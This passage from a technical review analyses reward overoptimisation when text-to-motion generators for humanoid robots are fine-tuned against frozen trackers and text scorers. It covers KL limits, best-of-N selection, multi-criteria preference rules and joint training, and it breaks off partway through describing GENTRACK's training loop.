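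r(W) − r(L) = b · [ log p(W)/p₀(W) − log p(L)/p₀(L) ]

DPO puts the right-hand side into a standard model of preferences, in which W beats L with probability σ(r(W) − r(L)). The result is the DPO loss, with β equal to the penalty weight b. The penalty restrains the generator only if the preferences are noisy. If W beats L every time, the loss keeps falling as the generator makes W more likely relative to L, whatever the value of β, so only the length of training limits how far the generator moves. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2024) similarly warn in *SoPo*, a preference method for text-to-motion generators, that training on a fixed set of pairs keeps widening the gap between winners and losers.

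Stopping early also limits D, because the generator moves further with every update. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that in language models trained without a penalty, D grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping sooner. For a given D, the penalised models scored higher on the reward they were trained on, but no higher on the true goal. The paper cautions that this may depend on the training settings.

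The clipping in GRPO doesn't limit D in this way, because many small updates can still add up to a large distance.

### The overoptimisation curve

Choosing a limit requires knowing how the true goal changes as D grows. Human judgements are expensive, so the OpenAI team behind *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" judge. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the team trained smaller proxy models on most of them. They then optimised language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d = √D, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

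R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy (this β is unrelated to the one in DPO). The peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores and less overoptimisation.

Two years later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. A reference model therefore does not remove the problem, and neither did correcting for answer length, a known source of bias in such judgements.

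These experiments used language models. *Flow-GRPO* and *EVA* show parts of the same pattern in images and video, but neither reports a full curve against D.

The earlier example with 50% failed jumps, 45% clean jumps and 5% standing shows what such a curve could look like for motion. As the penalty weakens, the optimum moves as follows:

| Distance from the original (nats) | Mean tracking reward | Share matching the text |
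|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 45% |
| 0.62 | 0.90 | 84% |
| 1.10 | 0.95 | 55% |
| 2.65 | 0.99 | 6% |
| 3.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

The best stopping point is 0.62 nats, but the tracking reward does not show where that point is. Finding it requires a separate measure of how well the motions match the text, such as *EVA*'s checks on held-out videos.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how large a budget the training data can justify. In their theoretical model, the true quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the optimiser learns about it only from M comparisons. The gain in true quality is then at most

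σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2qM) } )

where q is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget gives no guarantee of further improvement. The useful budget grows slowly, since ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the square-root-logarithm form explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

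A tracker can supply any number of comparisons, but they compare how well motions are executed. If execution carries no information about whether a motion fits the sentence, M is zero for that part of the goal, and the bound on improvement is zero at any budget. When many motions end in a fall, the comparisons carry some information about fit, so a modest budget can help.

### What a collapse costs

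The earlier figure of ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, for a complete collapse to standing holds if the original generator stood still in 5% of its outputs and the fine-tuned one keeps the same variety of standing motions. A partial loss produces a smaller divergence. In the earlier example where 35% of the original outputs were small hops, replacing everything with hops produces a divergence of only 1.05 nats.

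Useful changes can require a larger KL divergence from the original generator than harmful ones. If only 1% of the original outputs are jumps that the robot can land, always producing such jumps requires a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A limit high enough for the generator to learn the jump fully would then also let it collapse completely to standing, and a limit of 2 nats would prevent both. A KL limit can allow good changes and block bad ones only if the original generator already produces good motions much more often than easy but wrong ones.

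The budget in the formulation of Aouad and colleagues applies to the average over all prompts, which makes the limit looser still. With an average of 0.6 nats, a generator could collapse completely on a fifth of its prompts and leave the others unchanged. If jumps, squats and kicks make up that fifth, the generator could lose almost every difficult movement while the overall D stayed modest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* makes the more general point that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal within a small KL budget, while changes unrelated to the reward can use up a large one.

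This calculation also raises doubt about whether Yue and colleagues' penalty was active when their generator collapsed. On CMU, a complete collapse to standing could raise success by at most 0.57, from 0.43 to 1. GRPO divides this gain by the standard deviation, initially 0.495, which makes it about 1.15. At the listed penalty weight of 1.0, a generator that originally stood still 5% of the time would incur a much larger penalty of 3.0 for collapsing. The standard deviation shrinks later in training, but even at 95% success the scaled gain is only 2.6, still slightly below the penalty. So either the original generator stood still much more than 5% of the time for many prompts, or the penalty was off or weaker in practice than its listed weight suggests. The collapse is therefore weaker evidence that a strong penalty fails.

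### Rewards with extreme errors

A more severe failure is possible when the reward has no ceiling. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true goal and X is the error. They consider errors with a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ for every t > 0

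There is a proof that if errors in the measured reward make it heavy-tailed while the true goal stays light-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high measured reward and a KL divergence from the original policy close to zero, yet do no better than the original on the true goal. The proof constructs these policies by adding a tiny absolute amount to the probability of extremely high rewards.

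For example, suppose the chance that the original's reward exceeds x is 1/x³, for x above 1. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. Making them occur once in a thousand outputs doubles the average reward from 1.5 to about 3, but D is only about 0.013 nats. Almost all outputs stay the same, so a monitor that tracks D would show almost no change.

This version of the problem doesn't arise with tracking rewards, because only extremely high rewards cause it and tracking rewards have an upper limit. The pass-or-fail reward is at most 1, as is the exponential reward in *FlowHMR*. Ling and colleagues' score runs from 0 to 8. Zhang and colleagues' negative squared error has no lower limit, but it can't rise above zero. For a reward between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the rise in the average to √(D/2), which is 0.08 when D is 0.013 nats. Kwa and colleagues likewise say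 that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart.

A bounded reward can still cause the ordinary collapse. Their positive result is that optimisation under a weakening penalty improves the true goal without limit. It assumes light tails, a goal with no upper limit, and errors independent of the goal, but they note that this independence does not seem to hold in practice. In one of their counterexamples, the error varies only for outputs of ordinary quality and is zero for exceptional ones, so the highest measured rewards all come from ordinary outputs. The problem is worse for tracking because the errors directly favour wrong motions such as standing.

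A KL limit helps when an exploit is very unlikely under the original model. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that a language reward model would overrate, and the base model assigned the best one a log-probability of about −1,340. Using that sequence in 1% of outputs would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.026. By analogy, a KL limit should protect well against a contorted movement that exploits one simulator's contact model, if the original generator would almost never produce it, but much less against standing, which the original generator already produces.

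### The evidence from motion generation

Tan and colleagues claim that *SoPo* avoids reward hacking because of the KL term. In each preference pair, the winner is a recorded human motion for the sentence, and the loser is whichever of two to four fresh samples from the generator scores lowest on TMR, a text-motion scorer. If even that sample scores above a threshold, the update uses only the recorded motion.

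The method improved a strong diffusion generator on HumanML3D, where R@1 rose from 0.504 to 0.528 and FID fell from 0.450 to 0.174. But the main evidence for the claim about reward hacking is a user study and example motions. Tan and colleagues present the study as a chart and describe it without giving the number of raters. They also report no version without the KL term, so a good result in the study wouldn't show that the KL term caused it.

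Their own tests of the DPO strength β offer little support for the claim that this limit prevents hacking. With the other settings fixed, raising β from 0.25 to 1 changed R@1 from 0.523 to 0.525, less than the reported error of about 0.003 for comparable scores. If the limit prevented hacking, a fourfold change in its strength should probably have had a visible effect. The recorded winners are a more likely safeguard, since they tie the generator to human motion at any value of β.

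*SoPo* also doesn't use a tracker. Its reward measures agreement with the text, so standing still in response to "jump" would already score poorly. Even a much better study of *SoPo* therefore wouldn't show whether a KL limit prevents drift under a tracking reward.

### Choosing among samples instead of training

A team can also leave the generator unchanged, draw N motions for each sentence and keep the one with the highest score. This limits the movement automatically. If no two motions tie, a motion's probability changes by the factor

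p(X)/p₀(X) = N · F(X)^(N−1)

where F(X) is the share of the original generator's motions that score below X. Averaging the logarithm over the selected motions gives

D = ln N − (N − 1)/N

and ties can only make it smaller. For N = 8, D is at most about 1.2 nats. It grows slowly: at N = 32 it is 2.5, and at N = 60,000, the largest number tested in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, it is 10. Selection can still overoptimise, since that paper found that the gold score eventually falls here too.

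Selection also limits change more than its KL value alone would, because it can't make any motion more than N times as likely as before. If standing makes up 5% of the samples and always scores highest, the best of eight will be standing in 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, of cases. Fine-tuning with the same KL of 1.2 nats could raise standing to about 62%. The damage from selection also doesn't build up, because each new draw comes from the original generator.

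Memmesheimer and Behnke tested their selection method on a G1 robot, using eight motions per prompt from MoMask, a public text-to-motion generator. SONIC tracked the motions both in simulation and on the real robot. They ranked the simulated motions by safety rating and broke ties by tracking error.

| 200 prompts from HumanML3D | Robot stays upright | Clips passing the strictest safety check |
|---|---|---|
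| First sample | 83.5% | 33 |
| Best of 8 by movement features | 85.0% | 56 |
| Best of 8 by simulation | 89.5% | 85 |

The 95% intervals for the first and last rows overlap (77.7% to 88.0% and 84.5% to 93.0%), but both rows use the same samples, and selection can only turn falls into successes. It found a successful sample for 12 of the 33 prompts whose first sample fell. The gain is not limited to these 200 prompts, since the success rate on the full test set of 4,184 prompts rose from 80.5% to 89.5%. Three quarters of the improvement on the 200 prompts came from the first four samples.

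The text scores of the generated motions changed little. The distance between text and motion went from 2.82 for the first samples to 2.84 for the selected ones, and R@3 went from 0.79 to 0.78. R@1 fell from 0.47 to 0.43, or by about eight of the 192 prompts that the scorer could rate. Each R@1 value has a standard error of about 0.036. If the two values were independent, the 95% interval for the change would run from a loss of 0.14 to a gain of 0.06, but using the same prompts for both probably narrows it somewhat. The result rules out a collapse like the one Yue and colleagues found, but it is consistent with a real loss of several percentage points.

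Trials on the real robot give another reason for caution. The robot finished all 177 selected clips that the team tried still standing, but it never left the ground in 15 of the 19 clips for jumps and similar movements. Counting only whether it stayed upright would miss this failure. Memmesheimer and Behnke don't report how the unselected first samples would have done on the robot, so the tracker may have kept it on the ground regardless of which sample they chose.

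### Predicting falls without a simulation

The middle row of the table shows the results of a selection rule that takes less compute than simulation. It scores each generated motion on six features, such as how far the trunk leans and how low the pelvis drops. Across all 1,600 samples, this score predicted falls well (AUC 0.90), but using it to choose among eight candidates added only 1.5 points, a quarter of the gain from simulation. It did better on the complete test set, gaining 4 of the 9 points.

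Memmesheimer and Behnke explain that a score can separate risky prompts from safe ones yet fail to rank the candidates for a single prompt. Eight attempts at "bend down and pick something up" all lean forward, so leaning is a poor predictor of which one will stay up. The same concern applies to learned predictors of tracking reward, because GRPO also compares motions generated for the same prompt. High accuracy over a whole dataset therefore doesn't show that a predictor would give useful training signals.

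For each candidate motion, drawing a sample takes about one second, retargeting about 15 seconds, and simulation about three seconds of processor time. Eight candidates therefore take roughly two and a half minutes of computation for every new prompt, though they can run in parallel. With fine-tuning, most of the computation happens during training instead.

### Motions the generator never produces

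If each sample has probability u of being a usable motion, at least one of N samples is usable with probability 1 − (1 − u)^N. When u is 1%, that probability is about 8% with eight samples and reaches 50% with 69, but when u is zero, it stays at zero however many samples are drawn.

Choosing the best of eight samples helped more with jumps than with squats. For jumps and similar movements, it raised the share of prompts on which the robot stayed upright from 75% to 95%, so the generator often produced a workable attempt among the eight. For squats and bends, the share rose only from 50% to 57%, or from 15 to 17 of 30 prompts. On the other 13, the robot fell on all eight samples. Some of these failures came from retargeting. When the team added candidates from a second retargeting method, the robot stayed upright on at least one candidate for 77% of the squat and bend prompts.

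Searching the generator's noise can move its output further than random sampling can. Stölzle and colleagues use an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the noise towards more feasible motions, so the best-of-N formula no longer limits how far the output can move. They instead rescale each candidate's noise to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, as in ordinary sampling, which keeps the search closer to motions the generator learned to produce. The noise can still develop patterns that random draws would almost never contain.

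Training can change what the generator produces in the first place. Memmesheimer and Behnke ran their 200 prompts through the generator from *TEXEDO*, which was trained on human motion already retargeted to the G1. With one sample per prompt, the robot stayed upright 97.0% of the time, and selection added only one percentage point. Squats and bends reached 93%, partly because the *TEXEDO* generator's squats are shallower. The robot's lowest pelvis height was 0.55 metres, compared with 0.35 metres for the original generator.

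## Does a reward for matching the text solve the problem or move it?

A reward for matching the text makes the score depend on the instruction again. Standing still then scores poorly for "jump", because even a weak scorer places the two far apart. None of the generators covered here collapsed to standing when trained with such a reward. But the scorer is a second frozen network with its own errors, and one team found that training against it can make a generator repeat or merge the actions described in a sentence.

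### What the scorer measures

Zhang and colleagues use TMR, the scorer that also picked the losers in *SoPo*. Their text reward is the cosine of the angle between the vector for the instruction and the vector for the executed motion X′:

r_text = cos( E_text(instruction), E_motion(X′) )

TMR learned by matching recordings with their descriptions, which taught it to separate recorded jumps from recorded walks but gave it little practice at separating a good jump from a poor one. *EasyTune* (Tan, Weng and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group behind *SoPo*, also points out that a retrieval model only has to match motions with text, while a reward model has to rank motions by quality.

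It also matters whether the text reward scores the reference motion or the motion the robot executes. Yue and colleagues scored the reference. Suppose the reference is a full jump but the robot's feet never leave the floor, as in most of Memmesheimer and Behnke's jump trials. The reference still earns a high text score. If the reward is applied to the executed motion instead, a small hop that the robot completes scores higher than the failed jump.

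Scoring the executed motion penalizes the generator for the tracker's faults. If the tracker can't jump, a well-formed jump may earn no more than a badly formed one. A scorer trained on recordings may also be less accurate on simulated motion, which Ling and colleagues' classifier could tell apart from reference motion almost perfectly.

### Requiring a win on every score

Zhang and colleagues give each of the 12 executed motions for a prompt three scores. Besides tracking and text match, they penalise foot sliding:

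r_slide = −(share of frames with a foot below 5 cm and moving sideways faster than 0.5 m/s)

If a generator also receives target paths for certain joints, its motions get a fourth score for following them. One motion beats another only if it does better on every score. If each motion does better on at least one, the pair is discarded.

In the earlier example, a weighted sum could rank the jump, the hop or standing first, depending on the weight given to text match. Under the all-criteria rule, none of the three beats another, because better tracking always comes with a worse text match. The rule keeps pairs like a clean jump and a jump that ends in a fall, where the clean jump scores better on both tracking and text match. A motion therefore can't win a pair by giving up text match for easier tracking.

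However, this protection depends on the scorer's accuracy. Suppose the scorer wrongly rates the hop above the jump in 10% of comparisons. The hop already tracks better, so if it slides no more than the jump, those pairs pass the test, however small the hop's advantage in text score, and train the generator to hop. In the other 90%, the scorer is right and the rule discards the pair, so every remaining comparison between a jump and a hop favours the hop. The rule doesn't average out these mistakes, though pairs of clean and failed jumps may outweigh them.

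The rule also discards a lot of data. If the three scores were independent, one motion would beat the other on all three in a quarter of pairs (2 × (1/2)³), or about 16 of the 66 pairs among 12 samples. With four scores, it would be about eight. More pairs survive when the scores rise together, and fewer when they conflict. The generator may therefore learn least about the instructions where tracking and text match conflict most, and drift is most likely on those instructions.

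Zhang and colleagues don't report how many pairs they discarded. When they trained OmniControl, the generator that follows joint targets, on only 20% of the remaining pairs, its FID fell from 5.82 to 1.34. Training on all of them lowered it to 1.17, so the number of pairs seems to matter little. But the same rule had filtered the smaller set, so this test can't show the effect of losing most of the pairs for difficult movements.

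### Training on the winners as well

The preference loss can fall even if the winner becomes less likely, provided the loser becomes less likely faster. Zhang and colleagues warn that training on preferences alone can drift and harm quality, so they add a supervised term on the winning motions:

L = L_preference + λ · L_supervised(W)

Their tests on OmniControl show how much this term matters:

| Training | Control error | R@3 | FID | Jerk |
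|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.1998 | 0.612 | 5.82 | 115.1 |
| Preferences only (λ = 0) | 0.2348 | 0.613 | 5.28 | 116.8 |
| Supervised training on winners only | 0.1536 | 0.688 | 2.63 | 92.6 |
| Both, λ = 2 | 0.1421 | 0.725 | 1.17 | 72.1 |
| Both, λ = 10 | 0.1476 | 0.704 | 2.29 | 88.1 |

Training on preferences alone barely changed text match or smoothness and made the generator worse at reaching its joint targets. Supervised training on the winners did much better, and combining the two did best. The supervised training also indirectly rewards text match to some extent, because each winner had to match the text better than its loser.

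The all-criteria rule avoids the need to choose reward weights, but other settings still matter. With λ at 2, increasing the preference strength β from 20 to 50 raised FID from 1.17 to 4.41.

### Better text match, with smaller gains on the robot

The main text-to-motion test starts from MotionStreamer, a generator that already matched the text well after execution. These scores are for executed motions on a simulated human body:

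| Motion | Multimodal distance | R@3 | FID | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human motion | 16.02 | 0.8952 | 34.07 | 35.87 |
| Original generator | 17.17 | 0.8310 | 49.14 | 46.75 |
| Supervised training on winners only | 17.23 | 0.8355 | 49.22 | 48.30 |
| Preferences and supervised training | 16.95 | 0.8517 | 48.29 | 43.60 |

The full method closed about a third of the gap to recorded motion in R@3 and 29% of the gap in jerk, but only 6% of the gap in FID. These results show no sign that text match fell as the motion became smoother. Supervised training alone barely helped, unlike in the OmniControl tests. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small gain to MotionStreamer already matching the text well.

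They then retargeted the output to a simulated Unitree G1 without further training of the generator. R@3 rose from 0.7558 to 0.7640, while supervised training alone lowered it to 0.7430. Jerk improved from 95.1 to 90.1, but R@2 fell slightly, from 0.6620 to 0.6596. If the test had about 4,000 prompts, each R@3 value would have a standard error of roughly 0.007, so the gain of 0.008 on the G1 could easily be chance. The gain of 0.021 on the simulated human body is harder to attribute to chance.

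The benefit also depends on the starting generator. After the team retrained OmniControl to follow several joint targets at once, its R@3 was already 0.758, and it was 0.755 after they applied their method. FID still improved, from 0.75 to 0.66. So the text reward may mostly repair motions that used to fail during execution, and add little once the generator produces few of them.

### Three ways to combine the scores

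Zhang and colleagues compared their all-criteria rule with a weighted sum of normalised rewards on OmniControl. The weighted sum gave an FID of 1.61 and a control error of 0.1476, while the all-criteria rule gave 1.17 and 0.1421. They describe weighted sums as highly sensitive to the weights and prone to reward hacking, but they report only one weighting. Its results are very close to those from the tracking reward alone, which also gave an FID of 1.61. Perhaps the weights let tracking decide most of the rankings, in which case different weights might have worked better.

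A third option is to keep a separate set of preferences for each criterion. In *From Digital Human Interactions to Physics-Based Humanoid Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this for pairs of simulated humanoids that shake hands, box or help each other up. Their method, DIGHT, also draws 12 candidates per prompt and executes them with a frozen tracker. It builds one set of preference pairs from tracking error, one from energy lost to friction at the feet, one from floating above the ground and two from contact between the bodies.

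To win in the tracking set, a motion must have a lower tracking error and match the text more closely, but it doesn't have to float less. The friction and floating sets work the same way. Because the winner must always match the text more closely, these sets can't rank the same two motions in opposite directions. If motion A matches the text and tracks better than motion B but floats more, A wins in the tracking set and the floating set leaves the pair out.

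With three physical scores and a text score, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | A beats B if | Usable pairs if the scores are independent | Jump against an easier hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | its total is higher | all | depends on the weights |
| All-criteria rule | it is better on all four scores | 1 in 8 | no pair |
| Separate sets | it is better on text and on that set's score | 1 in 2 for each set | no pair in the tracking set |

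Separate sets therefore save many pairs that the all-criteria rule would discard. They are still vulnerable to the scorer's mistakes, as that rule is, because a hop that tracks better enters the tracking set whenever the scorer wrongly places it closer to the text. They also still need weights. Chen and colleagues train on a weighted sum of the losses from all the sets, giving more weight to a set when its current loss is high. If the losses for tracking, friction and floating are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, tracking gets half the weight and each of the others a quarter. Another constant determines the balance between these three and the contact sets.

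Chen and colleagues apply the text scorer to the reference motion. A reference handshake can therefore match the text even if the hands miss each other during execution, so contact has to be measured another way.

### Measuring contact by force

Chen and colleagues take the forces between the two bodies from the simulator and group them by region (core, head, arms, hands, legs and feet). Two regions count as in persistent contact if force appears in a large enough share of the frames within a short window, which filters out accidental bumps. The team also executes the recorded interaction with the same tracker and uses the resulting contacts as the standard.

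In the set for contact occurrence, if the recorded pair touch, the winner must reproduce at least one of their contacts and add no others, and the loser must have no contact at all. If the recorded pair don't touch, the winner must avoid contact and the loser must have some. The set for contact quality requires the winner to be closer to the recording in which regions touch, for how long and how hard, as well as closer to the text. (The paper doesn't make clear whether the occurrence set has a text condition too.) The first of these errors is

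E = 1 − (contacts in both motions) / (contacts in either motion)

If the recording has only hand-to-hand contact and the candidate adds hand-to-arm contact, E is 1/2. Both contact sets depend on recordings, so they tie the generator to human motion as well as to the text.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the interaction generator InterGen in several ways. R@1 here ranks the right description against 95 others, and force error is the difference from the executed recording in average contact force:

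| Training | R@1 | FID | Jerk | Force error (newtons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.474 | 1.54 | 149 | 577 |
| Supervised | 0.461 | 1.88 | 129 | 544 |
| Standard DPO | 0.472 | 1.50 | 135 | 491 |
| Separate preference sets | 0.486 | 1.47 | 112 | 428 |

Separate sets did best on every measure. On Inter-X, another dataset, their R@1 was only 0.003 higher than standard DPO's, and with a different generator R@1 fell from 0.599 to 0.594. These changes are small, so the safest reading is that text match held steady while the physical errors fell.

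In another test, the team added the preference sets one at a time. Tracking preferences alone reduced the force error from 577 to 528 newtons. Adding friction and floating preferences brought it to 496, and adding contact preferences brought it to 428, the largest single improvement. A generator rewarded only for motion that is easy to track would gain little from keeping two bodies pressing on each other with the right force.

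The reported results for this test don't include text match, and Chen and colleagues didn't train a version without the text condition, so we can't tell how much that condition prevented drift. Neither team compared separate sets with the all-criteria rule on the same generator.

### What happens when a generator optimises the scorer

Tan and colleagues leave out the tracker and optimise the text score directly. Their scorer is differentiable, so they can compute a gradient that shows how to change a motion to raise its score. Earlier methods pass this gradient back through the whole chain of denoising steps, and it fades before it reaches the early ones. Their method, *EasyTune*, updates the generator at every denoising step. It reached reward scores of 0.80 and 0.85, which none of the four other methods in the comparison reached within the training budget.

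The usual measures improved too. On HumanML3D, the R@1 of a generator called MLD rose from 0.481 to 0.581, and its FID fell from 0.473 to 0.132. But Tan and colleagues also show that the generator can stop following prompts correctly if training continues after the gains level off. Given a prompt to stand up, lift the right foot and put it down again, it kept lifting the foot. Given a prompt to squat, then stand up and move forward, it moved forward while squatting.

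Both motions contain most of the actions in the prompt. The scorer reduces a whole clip to one vector, which may capture the fact that a foot went up much better than it captures how often the foot went up or what came next. In the training recordings, people who lift a foot once usually put it down and carry on, so scoring those clips rarely requires counting the lifts. Repeating the action could then raise the score. A motion with the right actions in the wrong order can also score well, although standing still does not.

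Tan and colleagues recommend a KL penalty and early stopping, with the stopping point chosen on a validation set. With the penalty, R@1 fell only from 0.581 to 0.575 and diversity rose slightly, but FID worsened from 0.132 to 0.172. They don't compare the number of repeated or merged actions with and without the penalty. In a human evaluation of motions for 100 prompts, with five raters per motion, the raters preferred the fine-tuned generator. But this study used the version with the penalty, so it can't show how often the version without it goes wrong. Early stopping would not prevent repeated foot-lifting if the validation score rewards it.

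### Improving the scorer

A better scorer would leave less to exploit, but few datasets contain human judgements of which motions are better. Tan and colleagues therefore build preference pairs from the scorer's mistakes. For each description, they retrieve the ten recordings with the highest scores. If the correct recording is not among them, it becomes the winner, and the highest-scoring wrong one becomes the loser. Training then raises the winner's score relative to the loser's.

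This increased the share of descriptions that retrieved the right recording first from 67.6% to 69.3%. Generators trained against the improved scorer also did somewhat better than those trained against the old one. But the method can fail with a weaker scorer, because lowering the scores of wrong motions is easier than learning the right ones.

The losing clips in these pairs are also recordings of people. None come from the generator, so the scorer never trains on a clip of someone lifting a foot ten times when the text asks for one lift. To correct this, a team would have to add the generator's exploits as losing clips and repeat the process as the generator changes, much as Amigo and colleagues retrained their world model on the policies that exploited it.

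The improved scorer responds to realism to some extent. When Tan and colleagues gave it an empty text, it rated the recorded motion above the generated one for 48 of 50 prompts. But the generated motions came from the original MLD, so the test doesn't show whether the scorer would also give lower ratings to motions from a generator trained to maximize its score.

### When reward and metric share their errors

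These experiments measure how well motions match the text using networks much like the ones that supplied the reward. On the G1, Zhang and colleagues used a TMR scorer retrained on robot motion to evaluate a generator trained with a TMR reward. If both networks give high scores to the same wrong motions, some reward hacking will look like progress in the evaluation.

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Let the reward be s₁ = f + e₁ and the metric s₂ = f + e₂, where f is the true fit to the text and the e terms are errors. Suppose all three are normally distributed with the same variance, the errors are independent of f, and the correlation between e₁ and e₂ is ρ. If a team selects motions whose reward is higher by g, true fit rises by g/2 on average. The metric's error rises too, by ρg/2, so

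measured gain / true gain = 1 + ρ

If the reward and the metric are the same scorer, their errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1) and the measured gain is twice the true gain. If their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the metric doesn't overstate the gain. For two networks with the same design, trained on the same descriptions, ρ is probably between 0 and 1.

Another limit of these metrics is that once a generator scores above recorded human motion, a higher score no longer means that it is getting closer to what people do. Tan and colleagues' generator has an R@1 of 0.581, compared with 0.511 for recorded motion. This isn't proof of reward hacking, because another generator, MLD++, also beat recorded motion, with a score of 0.548, before they fine-tuned it. A typical jump may be easier to match with the word "jump" than one person's particular jump.

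Scorers can also become unreliable on unfamiliar material. Zhang and colleagues tested their generators on OMOMO, a dataset of people handling objects. On the G1, recorded motion had an R@3 of only 0.111, barely above the 0.094 expected from guessing among 32 candidates. Every version of OmniControl scored higher than the recordings, between 0.129 and 0.157. A text reward can be computed for any sentence without a recording, but on material like this it would be a poor measure of whether the motion is right.

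Human judgements avoid the shared errors, and Zhang and colleagues collected some for their robot videos. Chen and colleagues devised a check that needs neither human raters nor a text-motion scorer at test time. They used a language model, GPT-5.6-sol, to list which body parts must touch according to each description in their test set, without showing it any motion. They kept the answers that were consistent across repeated passes and reviewed them all by hand, which left 503 descriptions with 631 required contacts.

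| Measure on prompts that require contact | Original InterGen | DIGHT |
|---|---|---|
| Share of contacts that the text requires or allows | 38.29% | 46.77% |
| Share of required contacts that occur | 52.16% | 63.94% |
| Successful execution | 84.70% | 89.23% |

The scores in both rows rose, which is good evidence that the interactions became more faithful as well as easier to execute. Keeping the two bodies apart might have made execution easier, but it would have lowered the second row, and pressing them together everywhere would have lowered the first. The figures appear to describe the complete system, in which Chen and colleagues also retrain the tracker, so the generator may not account for all of the improvement. More than a third of the required contacts still didn't happen, and more than half of the contacts that did happen had no basis in the text.

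## Does it help to update the controller as well?

In most of the experiments so far, the tracker stayed frozen while the generator changed. Training both seems sensible because a generator shouldn't have to give up a movement that the robot could perform under better control, but an updated tracker's reward still doesn't take the text into account. *GENTRACK* compared the two approaches most directly and found that updating the tracker made little consistent difference. Text agreement also fell in that study when the researchers removed the ties to the original generator and its training data.

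### What a frozen tracker rules out

If the tracker falls on every cartwheel, the reward treats all cartwheels as failures, including those the robot could complete with a better tracker. Ling and colleagues tested several trackers on Wild-G1, a set of held-out motions. SONIC completed 47.2% of them, and Humanoid-GPT, another general tracker, completed 71.4%. So on at least 24% of the clips, SONIC failed and Humanoid-GPT succeeded with the same simulated robot. The real gap in ability may be smaller, because success only requires the pelvis to stay within 25 centimetres of its intended height, and Humanoid-GPT strayed further from the planned path on average.

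A better tracker would also weaken the pull towards easy motions. In the earlier three-motion example, jumps fell to 2% of the output at a penalty weight of 0.1. If more training raised the tracker's reward for the jump from 0.4 to 0.9 and for the hop from 0.8 to 0.95, while standing stayed at 1.0, jumps would make up 46% of the output at the same penalty weight and standing only 10%. Lowering the penalty weight to 0.02 would still raise standing to 60% and cut jumps to 5%. A better tracker therefore allows more optimisation before the drift becomes severe, but it would remove the pull entirely only if it followed every motion equally well, so that all motions earned the same reward.

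### The risks of a moving judge

When both models train together, the tracker is trained on the motions the generator produces. If the generator produces fewer jumps, the tracker may get worse at them, which lowers their reward and makes them rarer still. Both models could end up scoring very well on walking and standing but able to do little else.

Updating both models also makes scores hard to compare over time. If success rises from 60% to 80%, the tracker may have improved or the motions may have become easier. To tell which, researchers can run every generator with one fixed tracker and every tracker on one fixed set of motions. However, some generators may score too low with the fixed tracker. If a generator keeps difficult jumps because its own tracker has learned to perform them, the fixed tracker may fall on those jumps.

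Xu, Shi and colleagues (2025) faced the comparison problem in *PARC*. Their generator produces parkour motions from a terrain map and a target direction instead of a sentence. The team built the initial dataset from 14 minutes of recorded movement, which they expanded with variations. In each round, the generator trains on the dataset and produces one or two thousand motions on new terrain. The tracker learns to follow these motions, and those it completes are added to the dataset as the simulated body performed them. The generator receives no reward for producing motions that are easy to track.

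Tracking success rose from 27% to 68% between the first and fourth versions of the two models. But each tracker attempted motions from its own round's generator, so this increase alone doesn't show which model improved. Other measurements help show this because every generator faced the same 100 test terrains. The average distance from the target at the end of the path fell by more than two thirds, which would not have happened if the character had learned to stand still. The share of frames with implausibly sudden changes in acceleration fell from 10.7% to 2.7%.

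Xu and colleagues also trained a generator on uncorrected motions from the first round. It finished about as close to the target as the generator trained on corrected motions, but 18.7% of its frames had these sudden changes, compared with 4.4% for the other generator. It also produced jumps in which the character changed direction in mid-air. Physical correction mainly made the movement more plausible.

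This kind of loop could still favour easy motions, because only motions that the tracker completes enter the dataset, and their executed versions can lose part of the movement, as in *FlowHMR*. Parkour terrain offers some protection because a character that jumps too short a distance misses the next platform, whereas a sentence like "jump" sets no minimum distance. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully remove the risk of unnatural behaviour.

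A different group, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), kept the generator fixed and deliberately made the motions harder in *Iterative Closed-Loop Motion Synthesis for Scaling the Capabilities of Humanoid Control*. After each round, a language model uses the tracker's errors and difficulty ratings from two vision-language models to write harder prompts for dance, gymnastics, combat and other sports. The vision-language models also check that each generated motion matches its prompt before the tracker trains on it.

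The tracker's success rate on a fixed test of 2,201 clips rose from 55.9% in the first round to 76.9% after six more. The same type of tracker trained on AMASS scored 58.3%, so training a tracker on generated motion doesn't necessarily narrow its abilities. The generator never changed, however, so this experiment can't show whether a generator would drift.

### How GENTRACK trains both models

Ling and colleagues start with a generator that outputs G1 motions directly and a tracker that already works. They ran the whole procedure once with ProtoMotions as the tracker and once with SONIC. Each round has four steps:

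1. The generator produces several motions for each prompt. The system discards malformed ones and those that need missing scenery, such as a chair.
2. The tracker from the previous round, frozen for this step, attempts the remaining motions. Its errors and falls determine the reward.
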